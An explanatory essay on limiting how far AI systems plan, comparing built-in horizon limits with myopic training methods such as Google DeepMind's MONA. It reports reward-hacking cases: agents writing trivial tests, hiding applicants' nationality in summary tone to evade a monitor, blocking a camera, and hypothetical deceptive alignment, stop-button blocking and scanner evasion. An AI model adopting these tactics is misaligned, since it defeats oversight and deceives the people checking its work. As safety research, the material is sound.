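# Limiting how far an AI system plans: built-in limits compared with training for myopia

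## What a planning horizon is and the two ways to limit it

The planning horizon of an AI system is how far into the future it considers the consequences of its actions when choosing what to do. A chess program that examines three moves ahead has a short horizon, and a person who saves for retirement has a long one. Some AI safety researchers propose keeping the horizon of powerful systems short, either by building a limit into the system or by training it to plan only a short way ahead. Others expect a capable system to plan further ahead despite the limit.

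One proposal from online discussions of AI safety is a simple example of a limited planning horizon. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, has to maximise the expected amount of money in a bank account until one day from now, and then maximise the probability of shutting itself off. The agent could still do real damage in that day, for instance through fraud. But it would have much less use for months of work on its own capabilities, or for winning its overseers' trust in order to betray it later, because the balance stops counting before those efforts could increase it. A critic could object that the shutdown objective would give an agent bent on staying off a motive to remove anyone able to switch it on again. The designer could reply that the reward depends only on switching off, whatever happens afterwards.

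### Why a short horizon looks safe

Deception usually means giving up something now for a later gain. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The trainers reward the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The trainers correct any mistake during two training runs, then change nothing during three runs after release. If the robot goes to B in training, the trainers replace its objective with theirs and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and reaches B in all three later runs.

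The deception helps the robot only because its objective covers all five runs. If its objective covered only the current run, that objective would be just as wrong, but the robot would gain nothing by hiding it. It would head for B at once, and its trainers would see the fault and correct it.

The argument about power is similar. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They study agents that act perfectly under a given reward function, a rule that assigns a score to each state of the world. They ask which actions are best under most such rules. In their main example, an agent can go left into a small region or right into a region that contains a copy of the small one plus other states. Going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left. Similar reasoning applies in many environments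 where someone can shut the agent down, since an agent that is off has no options left.

This tilt disappears when the agent considers only the next state. If the reward of every state comes independently from the same distribution, the next state on the left is as likely to hold the higher reward as the next state on the right, and the larger region beyond makes no difference. However, the proofs concern perfect agents in formal models, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to trained systems for later work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also notes that more short-sighted agents might tend to accumulate short-term power, while far-sighted ones accumulate long-term power. The safety of a one-day horizon therefore depends on how much a system can do in a day, and a very capable system might do great harm within hours.

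### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

People who call a system short-sighted may mean any of five things: how many steps ahead it looks, how steeply it discounts future rewards, how long its training episodes are, how far into the future its goals extend, or how long a task it can complete. These can vary independently, and much of the disagreement about short horizons comes from inferring one from another.

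Look-ahead depth is the number of future steps that an explicit planning procedure simulates. The textbook section *Planning Horizon* sorts agents on roughly this basis. A finite horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, like a doctor who plans for one test and one treatment. An indefinite horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of stages that is not set in advance, like an agent that plans a walk to a place but not what it will do on arrival. An infinite horizon planner plans on running forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot from falling over. Some agents do not consider the future at all. The textbook calls a planner that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic.

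Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, an agent typically maximises a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1. If every reward equals 1, the sum is 1/(1−γ), which is a rough measure of the effective horizon, or how far ahead results influence a system's choices. The effective horizon is 1 step at γ = 0, 10 steps at γ = 0.9, and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, a common setting in simulated robot control.

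Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect what a system chooses. At γ = 0.9, a reward still keeps about 35 per cent of its weight after ten steps. After a hundred steps, a reward of 100,000 still counts for about 2.7, which is enough to outweigh an immediate reward of 1. Suppose the robot on the grid discounts each later run by γ. Going to B at once is worth 1, while waiting until after training is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. Waiting is worth more once γ exceeds roughly 0.68, so a modest discount would not have prevented the robot's deception.

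*Human irrationality* (2021), which models how people depart from rational choice, treats discounting and a fixed look-ahead as separate kinds of short-sightedness. One simulated person has a lower discount factor γ, while another counts the rewards of the next h steps equally and ignores anything later. A prize just past step h has no effect on the second person, however large it is.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports an experiment in which a planning agent could take a small reward at every step or wait for a much larger one. When γ was 0.4 or below, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 in total. At 0.6 or above it waited and collected 33,000, and at 0.5 it switched erratically between the two. By the formula, the effective horizon differs by less than one step between 0.4 and 0.6, but the total reward differs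 by a factor of about forty, because the agent's choice depends on the size of the delayed reward as well as on γ.

Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of all the future reward that follows from a given state. This allows a shallow planner to act on distant results. A program that simulates one step and then scores the resulting state with an accurate value function for γ = 0.99 has a look-ahead depth of 1 but an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

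An episode is the stretch of activity over which training sums reward, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, warns that the unit designers call an episode may differ from the period over which training can penalise the system for the results of its actions. He calls that period the incentivised episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can reflect results more than six months after an action, so the incentivised episode lasts six months at most. It may be much shorter, and designers have to examine the training process to find out.

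A system's goals may also extend beyond the period that training rewards. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It could instead learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, since that goal might earn just as much reward during the ten minutes. Training would not penalise the model for either ignoring or caring about what happens after the ten minutes.

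The length of task a system can complete is, by itself, weak evidence of how far ahead it looks, because a long task can consist of many small decisions, each rewarded separately. Carlsmith describes a company that wants long-term profit and trains a model with quick feedback, rewarding actions that look likely to produce that profit. He still thinks that long episodes and training for long tasks affect the chance that a system acquires goals extending beyond the episode, but he treats them as possible causes and leaves open how often such goals appear.

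### Limits by design and limits by training

A structural limit comes from a system's design and holds whatever the system learns. For example, a medical planner that can simulate only one test and one treatment has a structural limit of two steps. A learned limit exists only because training shaped how the system behaves or thinks. A chatbot would have a learned limit if its trainers rewarded each reply separately and it learned, as a result, to give no weight to anything after the current reply. Its design would still allow it to look further ahead.

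The bank-balance agent's makers could write the one-day cut-off into a planning program, or they could train a network on one-day returns and hope that it learns the same cut-off. A discount factor can also be used in both ways. In an explicit planner it directly controls the choice of action, whereas in training it controls only which results affect the updates. Myopic training is training in which results beyond a short time limit never affect the updates. A myopic system is one that gives no weight to such results, however its makers trained it. Whether myopic training produces a myopic system is an empirical question.

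The reason for doubt is that a trained network may itself search for good actions, possibly in pursuit of a different objective from the one its trainers used. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimisation. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for network settings that score well on the trainers' measure, called the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective its search pursues is the mesa-objective.

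The two objectives can lead to the same behaviour throughout training and still differ. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may walk competently to the furniture. The gold-coin model makes the same kind of error about time instead of colour.

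A mesa-optimiser's planning horizon matters most for deception. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a mesa-optimiser will pretend to agree with its trainers only if three conditions hold: its objective extends beyond the next parameter update, it has some model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. They were unsure when training would encourage such long-term objectives, but thought it most plausible where good performance requires planning across episodes. Their argument was theoretical, and they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

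### Three senses of myopia

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "myopic". A system with cognitive myopia does not think about the future. A system with value myopia may think about the future but places no value on it. A consequence-blind system chooses without considering how its own actions affect the future. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind current chatbots, can be myopic in one of these senses but not another. In their first stage of training, they learn to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in text that already exists.

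This training does not produce cognitive myopia. If the text is the record of a chess game and the next token is a move by a strong player, the model can predict that move better by thinking ahead to how the opponent would reply several moves later.

It also does not produce value myopia, although the stated task is to predict only one token at a time. In a transformer, the network design that these models use, the calculations for later tokens can draw on those for earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the earlier calculations partly to improve later predictions, and can sacrifice a little accuracy on the next token to gain accuracy on later ones. Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on janus's post, attributes this tradeoff to limited capacity, since a network with unlimited resources would not need to make it.

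Engineers can remove the incentive by blocking the training signal that runs from later predictions to earlier calculations. janus reports informal experiments with four ordinary models and four modified this way, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The modification reduced performance only slightly in the smallest model and more as size increased, though janus gives no figures and calls the work preliminary. A modified model would still predict better by thinking ahead in the chess example, so value myopia does not imply cognitive myopia.

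The same training is, in theory, consequence-blind. The text exists before the model makes any prediction, so no prediction can change what comes next. Oesterheld gives an example in which one value of the first item always leads to a second item that is easy to predict, and another value leads to one that is hard to predict. A model that could steer events would score better by predicting the first of these values more often. Training doesn't reward this, because the actual first item stays the same whatever the model predicts. The argument weakens once the training text includes the output of language models, since the data may then depend on what the model does. Consequence-blindness also doesn't rule out many kinds of behaviour. For example, a model that predicts people who seek power will write power-seeking text, even if it has nothing to gain from it.

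The separation holds in the other direction too. Q-learning learns an estimated value for each available action, and with γ = 0 it nominally ignores all later reward. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* points to the surprising result that a particular form of Q-learning with γ = 0 may still produce systems that are not consequence-blind.

All these statements describe what training encourages, and janus adds that a myopic training goal does not guarantee a myopic model. Researchers take three positions on this problem. Some would build the limit into the architecture, and others would train systems to be myopic, for example by rewarding each action according to how much a person approves of it. A third group holds that a useful system will plan ahead whatever limit its makers set, because hard tasks require planning. The groups disagree on four points: whether limiting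 one component limits the whole system, whether networks trained on short-term objectives plan ahead internally, whether training for short-term reward produces short-term aims, and whether anyone can check a limit before a system goes into use.

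## The case for building the limit into the architecture

A designer can know a structural limit before training starts. If a planning program stops its simulation after ten steps, anyone who reads the code can see that. When a network has instead learned to ignore distant results, its makers have to infer this from its behaviour, which may have several explanations, as with Carlsmith's coin-collecting model. A planner whose simulated world ends after ten minutes cannot plan for coins after that point, however its training generalises.

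A structural limit should also survive later training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on new data. This can change anything the model has learned, but it does not change the line of code that ends the simulation. This is an inference from how such systems work, not an experimental result. It also assumes that developers leave the code alone, since anyone who can edit it can raise the limit from ten steps to a thousand.

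Drexler (2019) makes a similar argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* about the information and resources a system receives. A system cannot do a task that requires information it has never had, and a component cannot pass on information it lacks. He argues that such restrictions hold at any level of intelligence, whether engineers train the system or program it by hand. Engineers can therefore rely on them without understanding what happens inside the network.

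Researchers have proposed at least five designs of this kind. The designs limit different quantities, and several would still allow an agent to plan far ahead.

### Simulating only N steps

The most direct design is in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), which describes an agent that runs forever but plans only N steps ahead. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.

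He describes the agent in terms of two worlds. The learning world is the environment where the agent acts and records what happens. From this record it learns to predict which state will follow a given state and action. The planning world is a new simulation that the agent builds at every step from the current state, the learned predictions and a reward function. The agent finds the best course of action in the simulation, then takes the first action of that course in the learning world.

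An ordinary agent of this type simulates a future without end. The short-time-horizon agent simulates a future that stops after N steps, so it maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(N−1)·r_N

Holtman calls this counterfactual planning because the simulation is deliberately wrong. The real world continues after step N, and so does the agent.

Suppose N is 10. At step 1 the agent considers results up to step 10, and at step 2 it considers results up to step 11, so it starts to consider a reward at step 15 when it reaches step 6. But a project that reduces reward now and increases it only 15 steps later never looks worthwhile, because when the agent would have to start, the increase always lies beyond the end of the simulation.

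Holtman claims that this agent has three safety properties. It will never start a plan to build new capabilities that become useful only after more than N steps, so its overseers have less to foresee when they interpret its actions. Its reward function is easier to write, because a mistake about events in the far future has no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness, for example by preparing a trap that takes longer than N steps to close.

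The agent has no direct reason to remove the cut-off, even if a longer horizon would earn it more reward in the real world. It maximises the sum of rewards in its simulation, which contains none after step N, so a longer horizon would add nothing to that sum. Holtman argues similarly that a related agent with safety interlocks, such as a stop button and a timer, has no direct reason to disable them, because it picks actions that maximise reward in the planning world, where the interlocks do not exist. In his view, people who expect the agent to disable them are confusing the planning world with the real one.

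The interlock agent may still have indirect reasons to block its stop button. Holtman imagines that an agent rewarded for making paperclips might threaten to kill people unless they help, and first block access to the button to make the threat more effective. A short horizon would prevent this only if the threat took more than N steps to produce results. The agent's learned predictions may also be wrong, or it may do damage while trying random actions to learn. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and he recommends several redundant safety mechanisms with human oversight.

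His design bounds the number of steps simulated (the look-ahead depth), but not how long the agent runs, what it can reach or how much it can do in one step. Ten steps could span ten seconds or ten months, depending on the length of each step. The bound also holds only if no other component, such as a learned value function, estimates what happens after step N.

### Holding only k items

A designer could also limit planning through memory. Suppose a planner has a memory buffer with k slots, each slot holds one step, and the planner can evaluate a plan only when every step is in the buffer. Its plans then can't be longer than k steps. The limit is lower if the goal and the current situation also take up slots. For example, if they take up two of seven slots, a plan can have at most five steps.

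The buffer limits how long a plan can be more than how many plans the program can consider. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences. A program with room for one five-step sequence and a note of the best first move so far can examine all of them in turn, but it has no room for a sixth step.

The argument depends on each slot holding one step, but a step can be any size. "Get a degree, find a job, save for retirement" fits into three slots and covers more than forty years. A buffer therefore limits the number of steps held, but it limits the planning horizon only if the designer also controls how much time one step can cover.

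People have limited working memory, so research on human planning might show how memory and look-ahead are related. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes several relevant experiments. In one, participants watched a lattice of disks scroll down a touchscreen and traced a path through it, earning more for larger disks. Their choices were consistent with planning several steps ahead. To save effort, they looked fewer steps ahead or recalculated less often, rather than calculating less precisely. This fits the idea that people reduce planning depth first when mental resources are short.

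Other results show that people abandon branches that look unpromising and divide a task into subtasks, rather than simply searching to a fixed depth and stopping. One model that reproduces several patterns in human behaviour searches forward to some depth and then uses habitual values in place of later consequences, much like a shallow planner with a value function.

Planning depth also grows with practice. Researchers studied a game in which two players try to get four tokens in a row on a four-by-nine board. Play can continue from about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions, too many for anyone to search exhaustively. Expert players planned more steps ahead than novices and overlooked fewer features of the board.

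The evidence from chess is more disputed. Some studies found that stronger players search deeper, while others found no difference. When researchers made players count backwards while choosing moves, which disrupts search but leaves pattern recognition intact, experts' play worsened more than novices' did. In 1973 Chase and Simon found that players were better at reconstructing legal positions from memory than scrambled ones. They proposed that players store familiar groups of pieces as single "chunks", which lets them avoid the limits of memory.

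If this explanation is right, the same number of slots can hold more after learning, so the length of plan they can represent may grow. That weakens the claim that a memory limit does not depend on what the system learns. Kuperwajs and colleagues give no figure for how much look-ahead a given memory capacity allows, and they list the best way to search with limited memory as an open question.

### Capping the scene

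Robert Kralisch's *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture* divides an agent's knowledge between a large store, the Prop-room, and a small workspace, the Stage. The Prop-room contains general concepts and the relations between them, and the Stage contains a model of the current scene. Both are hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. When the agent sees a tree, it copies the general concept of a tree from the Prop-room to the Stage and adds as much detail as its current objective requires.

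The Stage then works in a cycle. The agent fills it from its previous prediction, its sensors, its current objective and a reference frame, which sets the scope of the scene. The agent uses the facts it is sure of to narrow down the ones it is unsure of. Finally, it predicts the next state of the scene, including its own next action, and this prediction guides what it does. A general goal such as finding food becomes a concrete one, such as walking to a piece of fruit the agent can see.

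Kralisch suggests that designers could cap the scope of these reference frames instead of letting a learning algorithm find the most useful scope. Training that rewards performance would favor a wider scope whenever it helped, while a fixed cap would stay where the designer set it. The Stage should also be fairly easy to inspect, since it represents the current objective explicitly alongside everything else the agent is considering.

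The cap limits the scope of the scene, but Kralisch doesn't give it a value or fix the number of items the Stage can hold, so the k-slot argument doesn't apply to the architecture as he describes it. He also wants the agent to learn long plans. In his example, aims for a year constrain what to do each month, which constrains each week and day. A designer would have to set the cap low enough to exclude the year-long frame. Kralisch also expects later versions to include a second stage for imagined scenes, which would need its own cap.

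The architecture is a proposal with no reported results. Kralisch hoped to test a small version in two-dimensional games or a simplified Minecraft, and he wrote that he did not strongly expect the idea to work.

### Staying within a human range

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed a broader restriction in February 2023. Its research programme, Cognitive Emulation, aims to build "predictably boundable systems" whose abilities stay within a roughly human range. The company wants a system to be good at chess for the same reasons people are. Such a system would copy the logic of human thought rather than the physical brain, and combine simple components that engineers understand.

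Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when it works but nobody knows how. Its designers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they use it. The company argues that today's developers can't predict which abilities a larger model will have, so they can't tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous. If developers understood every component, they could set the limit in advance. Conjecture would consider the approach successful if such systems could replace the people in any plan that relies on them, without much change in how the plan works.

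Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because, in its view, most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Its later *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023, still online in August 2026) lists more clearly what the design avoids. Developers would not scale models up without a cap, build autonomous agents or swarms of them, rely on large opaque models, or let automatic optimisation produce all of a system's behaviour. They would build modules for specific tasks and keep a person involved. Conjecture claims that this would give developers a clear overview of the system's capabilities during development and guarantees about its behaviour in use. The page describes these as properties of the design and reports no test of them.

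Cognitive Emulation limits a system to human abilities, but this may not limit its planning horizon, since people can plan decades ahead. The restriction on autonomous agents would probably limit long plans more than the cap on abilities would. A commenter on the original post also questioned whether human-level abilities are safe, since people do not seem to know how to build even a corporation whose leaders behave safely.

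### Bounding the task

Drexler would limit the task rather than the AI system that performs it. In a 2018 talk, published by EA Global as *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His later report develops this into a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems would together do everything people might want from a single general agent, including developing new AI systems.

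Drexler responds to the instrumental convergence thesis, which claims that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. He points out that the thesis applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent translator would not need a wider one. When a task ends soon and has a narrow scope, trying to gain power wastes resources.

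Limits on planning still allow large projects, because the work can be divided into tasks that each have their own scope and deadline. Drexler divides the provision of a service into tasks such as asking users what they want, choosing a system, supplying it with resources, monitoring its quality and upgrading it. Developing a translation system is a separate task from translating, so the translation system does not need to improve itself. Developers can also use fixed copies of a system that keep no memory between problems, so a copy cannot carry a plan from one job to the next.

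Some of these limits are structural and others are learned. A time limit, a restriction on computing power and the absence of memory between jobs hold whatever the system learns. But Drexler also expects developers who train for speed and low cost to remove any planning that the task does not need, so that components have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If planning further ahead improved performance enough to justify the extra time and expense, the same training would preserve it.

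Drexler's design limits how long each task lasts, what it covers, and what resources it can use. He acknowledges that people could combine bounded services into a system that acts as a general agent, and that some combinations could behave unexpectedly. He leaves open how many tasks are as self-contained as translation.

### Sealing the room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) combine a time limit with a physical barrier. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for the remaining steps. If nobody leaves, the episode ends when the time limit is reached.

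The agent maximises only the reward that remains in the current episode. In an episode of m steps, numbered from 0 to m−1, an agent at step j maximises the expected value of

r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)

The end of the simulation moves forward as Holtman's agent acts, whereas BoMAI's horizon shrinks until only one reward is left at the last step. BoMAI could work out that an outside world exists, but it can affect that world only after the operator leaves. By then all the rewards it tries to maximize are fixed, so taking over the world would not increase them.

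Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn how rewards work, and its experience may not show whether the reward is the number the operator typed or the number stored in the computer's memory. If the agent believed it was the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later alter that number. The room does not prevent this, because the problem is in what the agent believes.

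They address it by changing which models of the world the agent prefers. Each model has ℓ cells of memory for its calculations during an episode, and the agent gives it an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of ten billion. A model that tracks both the room and the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room, so the agent should come to reject the larger model.

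The result is a theorem about the long run. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent uses only models in which its actions cannot raise its current rewards through the outside world. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than a correct one. To support this assumption, Cohen and colleagues report that memory use increased with environment size among above-median agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is only indirect evidence for an assumption about models of the whole world.

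A second theorem shows that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, which become rarer over time, and the agent learns from the results. But the method is "wildly intractable", since the agent would have to simulate the entire world under many models. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the design and keeps the claim that the agent is "probably asymptotically unambitious".

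Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for the period before the agent's beliefs settle. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also consider whether the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside, and reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by leaving and doing nothing. This reply works if the operator recognises the threat. It does not help with an answer that looks useful but causes harm when someone applies it, because the agent has no reason either to cause that harm or to avoid it.

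BoMAI's design limits how long an episode lasts and the agent's contact with the outside world during it. These limits hold whatever the agent learns, but the safety theorem also depends on the agent learning a suitable model of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues likewise note that even when a causal diagram shows that an agent has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world, its designers cannot immediately conclude that it will behave well.

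## The case for training systems to be myopic

Holtman's cut-off and Kralisch's Stage both depend on a planner or workspace that engineers design by hand. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks that acquire their abilities in training, and no line of their code sets how far ahead they plan. But developers can choose which results affect a network's updates, so they can shorten the horizon of training without redesigning the network or knowing how it reaches its decisions.

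Training for myopia can require only a small change to an existing training program. Suppose an agent has finished a task of twenty steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the reward that followed it in the task. To train the same agent myopically, developers can cut the record into twenty one-step episodes and run the same algorithm on them. They can also cut it into longer pieces, measure how safety and performance change, and pick a horizon between one step and the whole task.

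Ease of adoption matters if powerful systems arrive soon. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful systems by 2030, so they focus on safety methods that fit easily into current training.

The drawback is that a network trained only on immediate results may never learn to do work whose benefits come later. For example, if trainers reward only working code and update one step at a time, planning a program before writing it brings the agent no reward. Supporters of myopic training therefore want the foresight to come from somewhere else.

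### Letting the overseer look ahead

In approval-directed training, an overseer (a person or a trusted model) scores each action by how useful it looks for the long run. The agent receives the score immediately, before anyone sees what the action leads to. For example, if a research agent proposes to back up its raw data, the overseer may approve because it expects the backup to be useful in a month. Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014.

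An agent trained this way can still work on long projects, because steps approved one at a time can serve a goal that is months away. But it learns to pursue only those long projects in which each step makes sense to the overseer when the agent takes it.

The most developed version is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Google DeepMind published in January 2025. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They distinguish single-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering a user to get a good rating, from multi-step hacks, which take at least two steps, all of them necessary.

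Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it. That fails when they can't detect the problem, and training against a detector can make the problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make a profit that discovers it can earn money by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If trainers then penalise the agent whenever the scanner detects such code, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would gain from compressing the code only if compression looked useful to the overseer, so the overseer doesn't need to have thought of this trick.

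### The two objectives

At step i of a task that ends at step T, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the expected value of

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T

MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

r_i + A_i

Here A_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Without this term, the objective would be that of a greedy agent with γ = 0. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's results, because otherwise those results would re-enter the updates through the approval score.

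Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove how MONA changes an agent's incentives. They say that an agent has a control incentive over some part of the world if it could score higher by controlling that part directly. An ordinarily trained agent has this incentive over every later state and reward in the task. A MONA agent has it only over the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval it receives for that action. It still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, but no reason to make the overseer easier to mislead later.

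Two more theorems concern how capable such an agent could be. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible agent would earn, MONA produces an optimal agent. If it equals the future reward that a human expert would earn, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the highest-scoring action at every step, including actions the expert would recognise as good but would not have thought of. Both results assume that the approval is exact and that training always finds the best action.

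### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, a language model solved programming problems using test-driven development. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote code to pass them. The experiment represents future tasks in which people cannot fully check an agent's work and depend on the agent for part of the evaluation.

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. A fixed copy of it scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of that weight.

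After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way was cheating. Asked to write a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as input. That list is already in order, so a function that returns its input unchanged passes every test. That function is also a few characters shorter than one that sorts, so the length penalty favoured it slightly. Later, the agent repeated one test ten times and wrote code that always returned the same answer.

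Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Suppose also that weak and thorough tests are equally correct, so both earn 0.1, and that the code then earns 1.0 on weak tests and 0.7 on thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total reward, 1.1 for weak tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write weak tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases and applies the code reward only to the code-writing step, so the agent gains nothing by writing tests that are easier to pass.

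The MONA agent simply sorted the list. In a problem about capitalising words, its tests included whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces, while the other agent tested only single words and an empty string. Myopic training removed the pressure to write weak tests, but it did not teach the agent to write thorough ones, since the overseer never rewarded this breadth.

Both agents received exactly the same scores at each step, so the difference in results comes from the training horizon, not better supervision. Farquhar and colleagues trained each agent ten times and checked the code against separate, high-quality tests. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training than the MONA agent but did worse on these tests. They report this as training curves, without a single summary number. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

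The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve its performance. Without this instruction, ordinary training still led to cheating, while MONA avoided it but taught the agent nothing new. MONA also does not prevent a simpler hack, in which the agent could use the second step to write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer, because this needs no preparation in the first step.

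### Hidden signals in loan decisions

The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a loan application and wrote a summary of the relevant factors. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A monitor, also a Gemini model, penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted the correct decision only 70 per cent of the time. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

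The ordinary agent scored above this ceiling while its monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1, so it was using nationality without mentioning it. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the agent summarised her finances neutrally or favourably. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. The agent then used the tone of its own summary as a signal to reject her.

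The MONA agent scored about 0.4, the best possible without using nationality, and avoided the penalty. Changing the nationality on the applications made no real difference to its score, but the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. MONA's reward was lower than the ordinary agent's, but that counts as worse performance only by the measure that the hack exploited. Each result comes from five training runs.

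The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. If so, removing the monitor's penalty from training would not have prevented the hidden signal.

To test whether this was really a multi-step hack, the researchers gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini, which then made the decisions. Early in the agent's training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was mostly exploiting the way any Gemini model would react to a negative summary. Later the agent did clearly better than the copy, because by then it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the signal.

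### Blocking the camera

The language-model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a simple four-by-four grid world. The agent can push boxes into a hole, and the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

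The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, in an episode of at most 50 steps. Taking 20 extra steps to block the camera would lose it 0.2 but gain it 1 from the second box, so an agent that considers the whole episode will cheat. The overseer's approval came from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that solved the task as intended. The researchers added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

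They then varied M, the number of steps of reward the agent took into account. The objective adds the rewards of the next M steps to the overseer's approval of the position the agent has reached by then. With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, and longer horizons made cheating more common. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

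Making the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more steps, widened the safe range of horizons. This gives developers a way to trade safety against performance, but outside a toy world they would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to use a low estimate.

The researchers also trained neural networks on the task with PPO, a standard algorithm, and released the data. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in these data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

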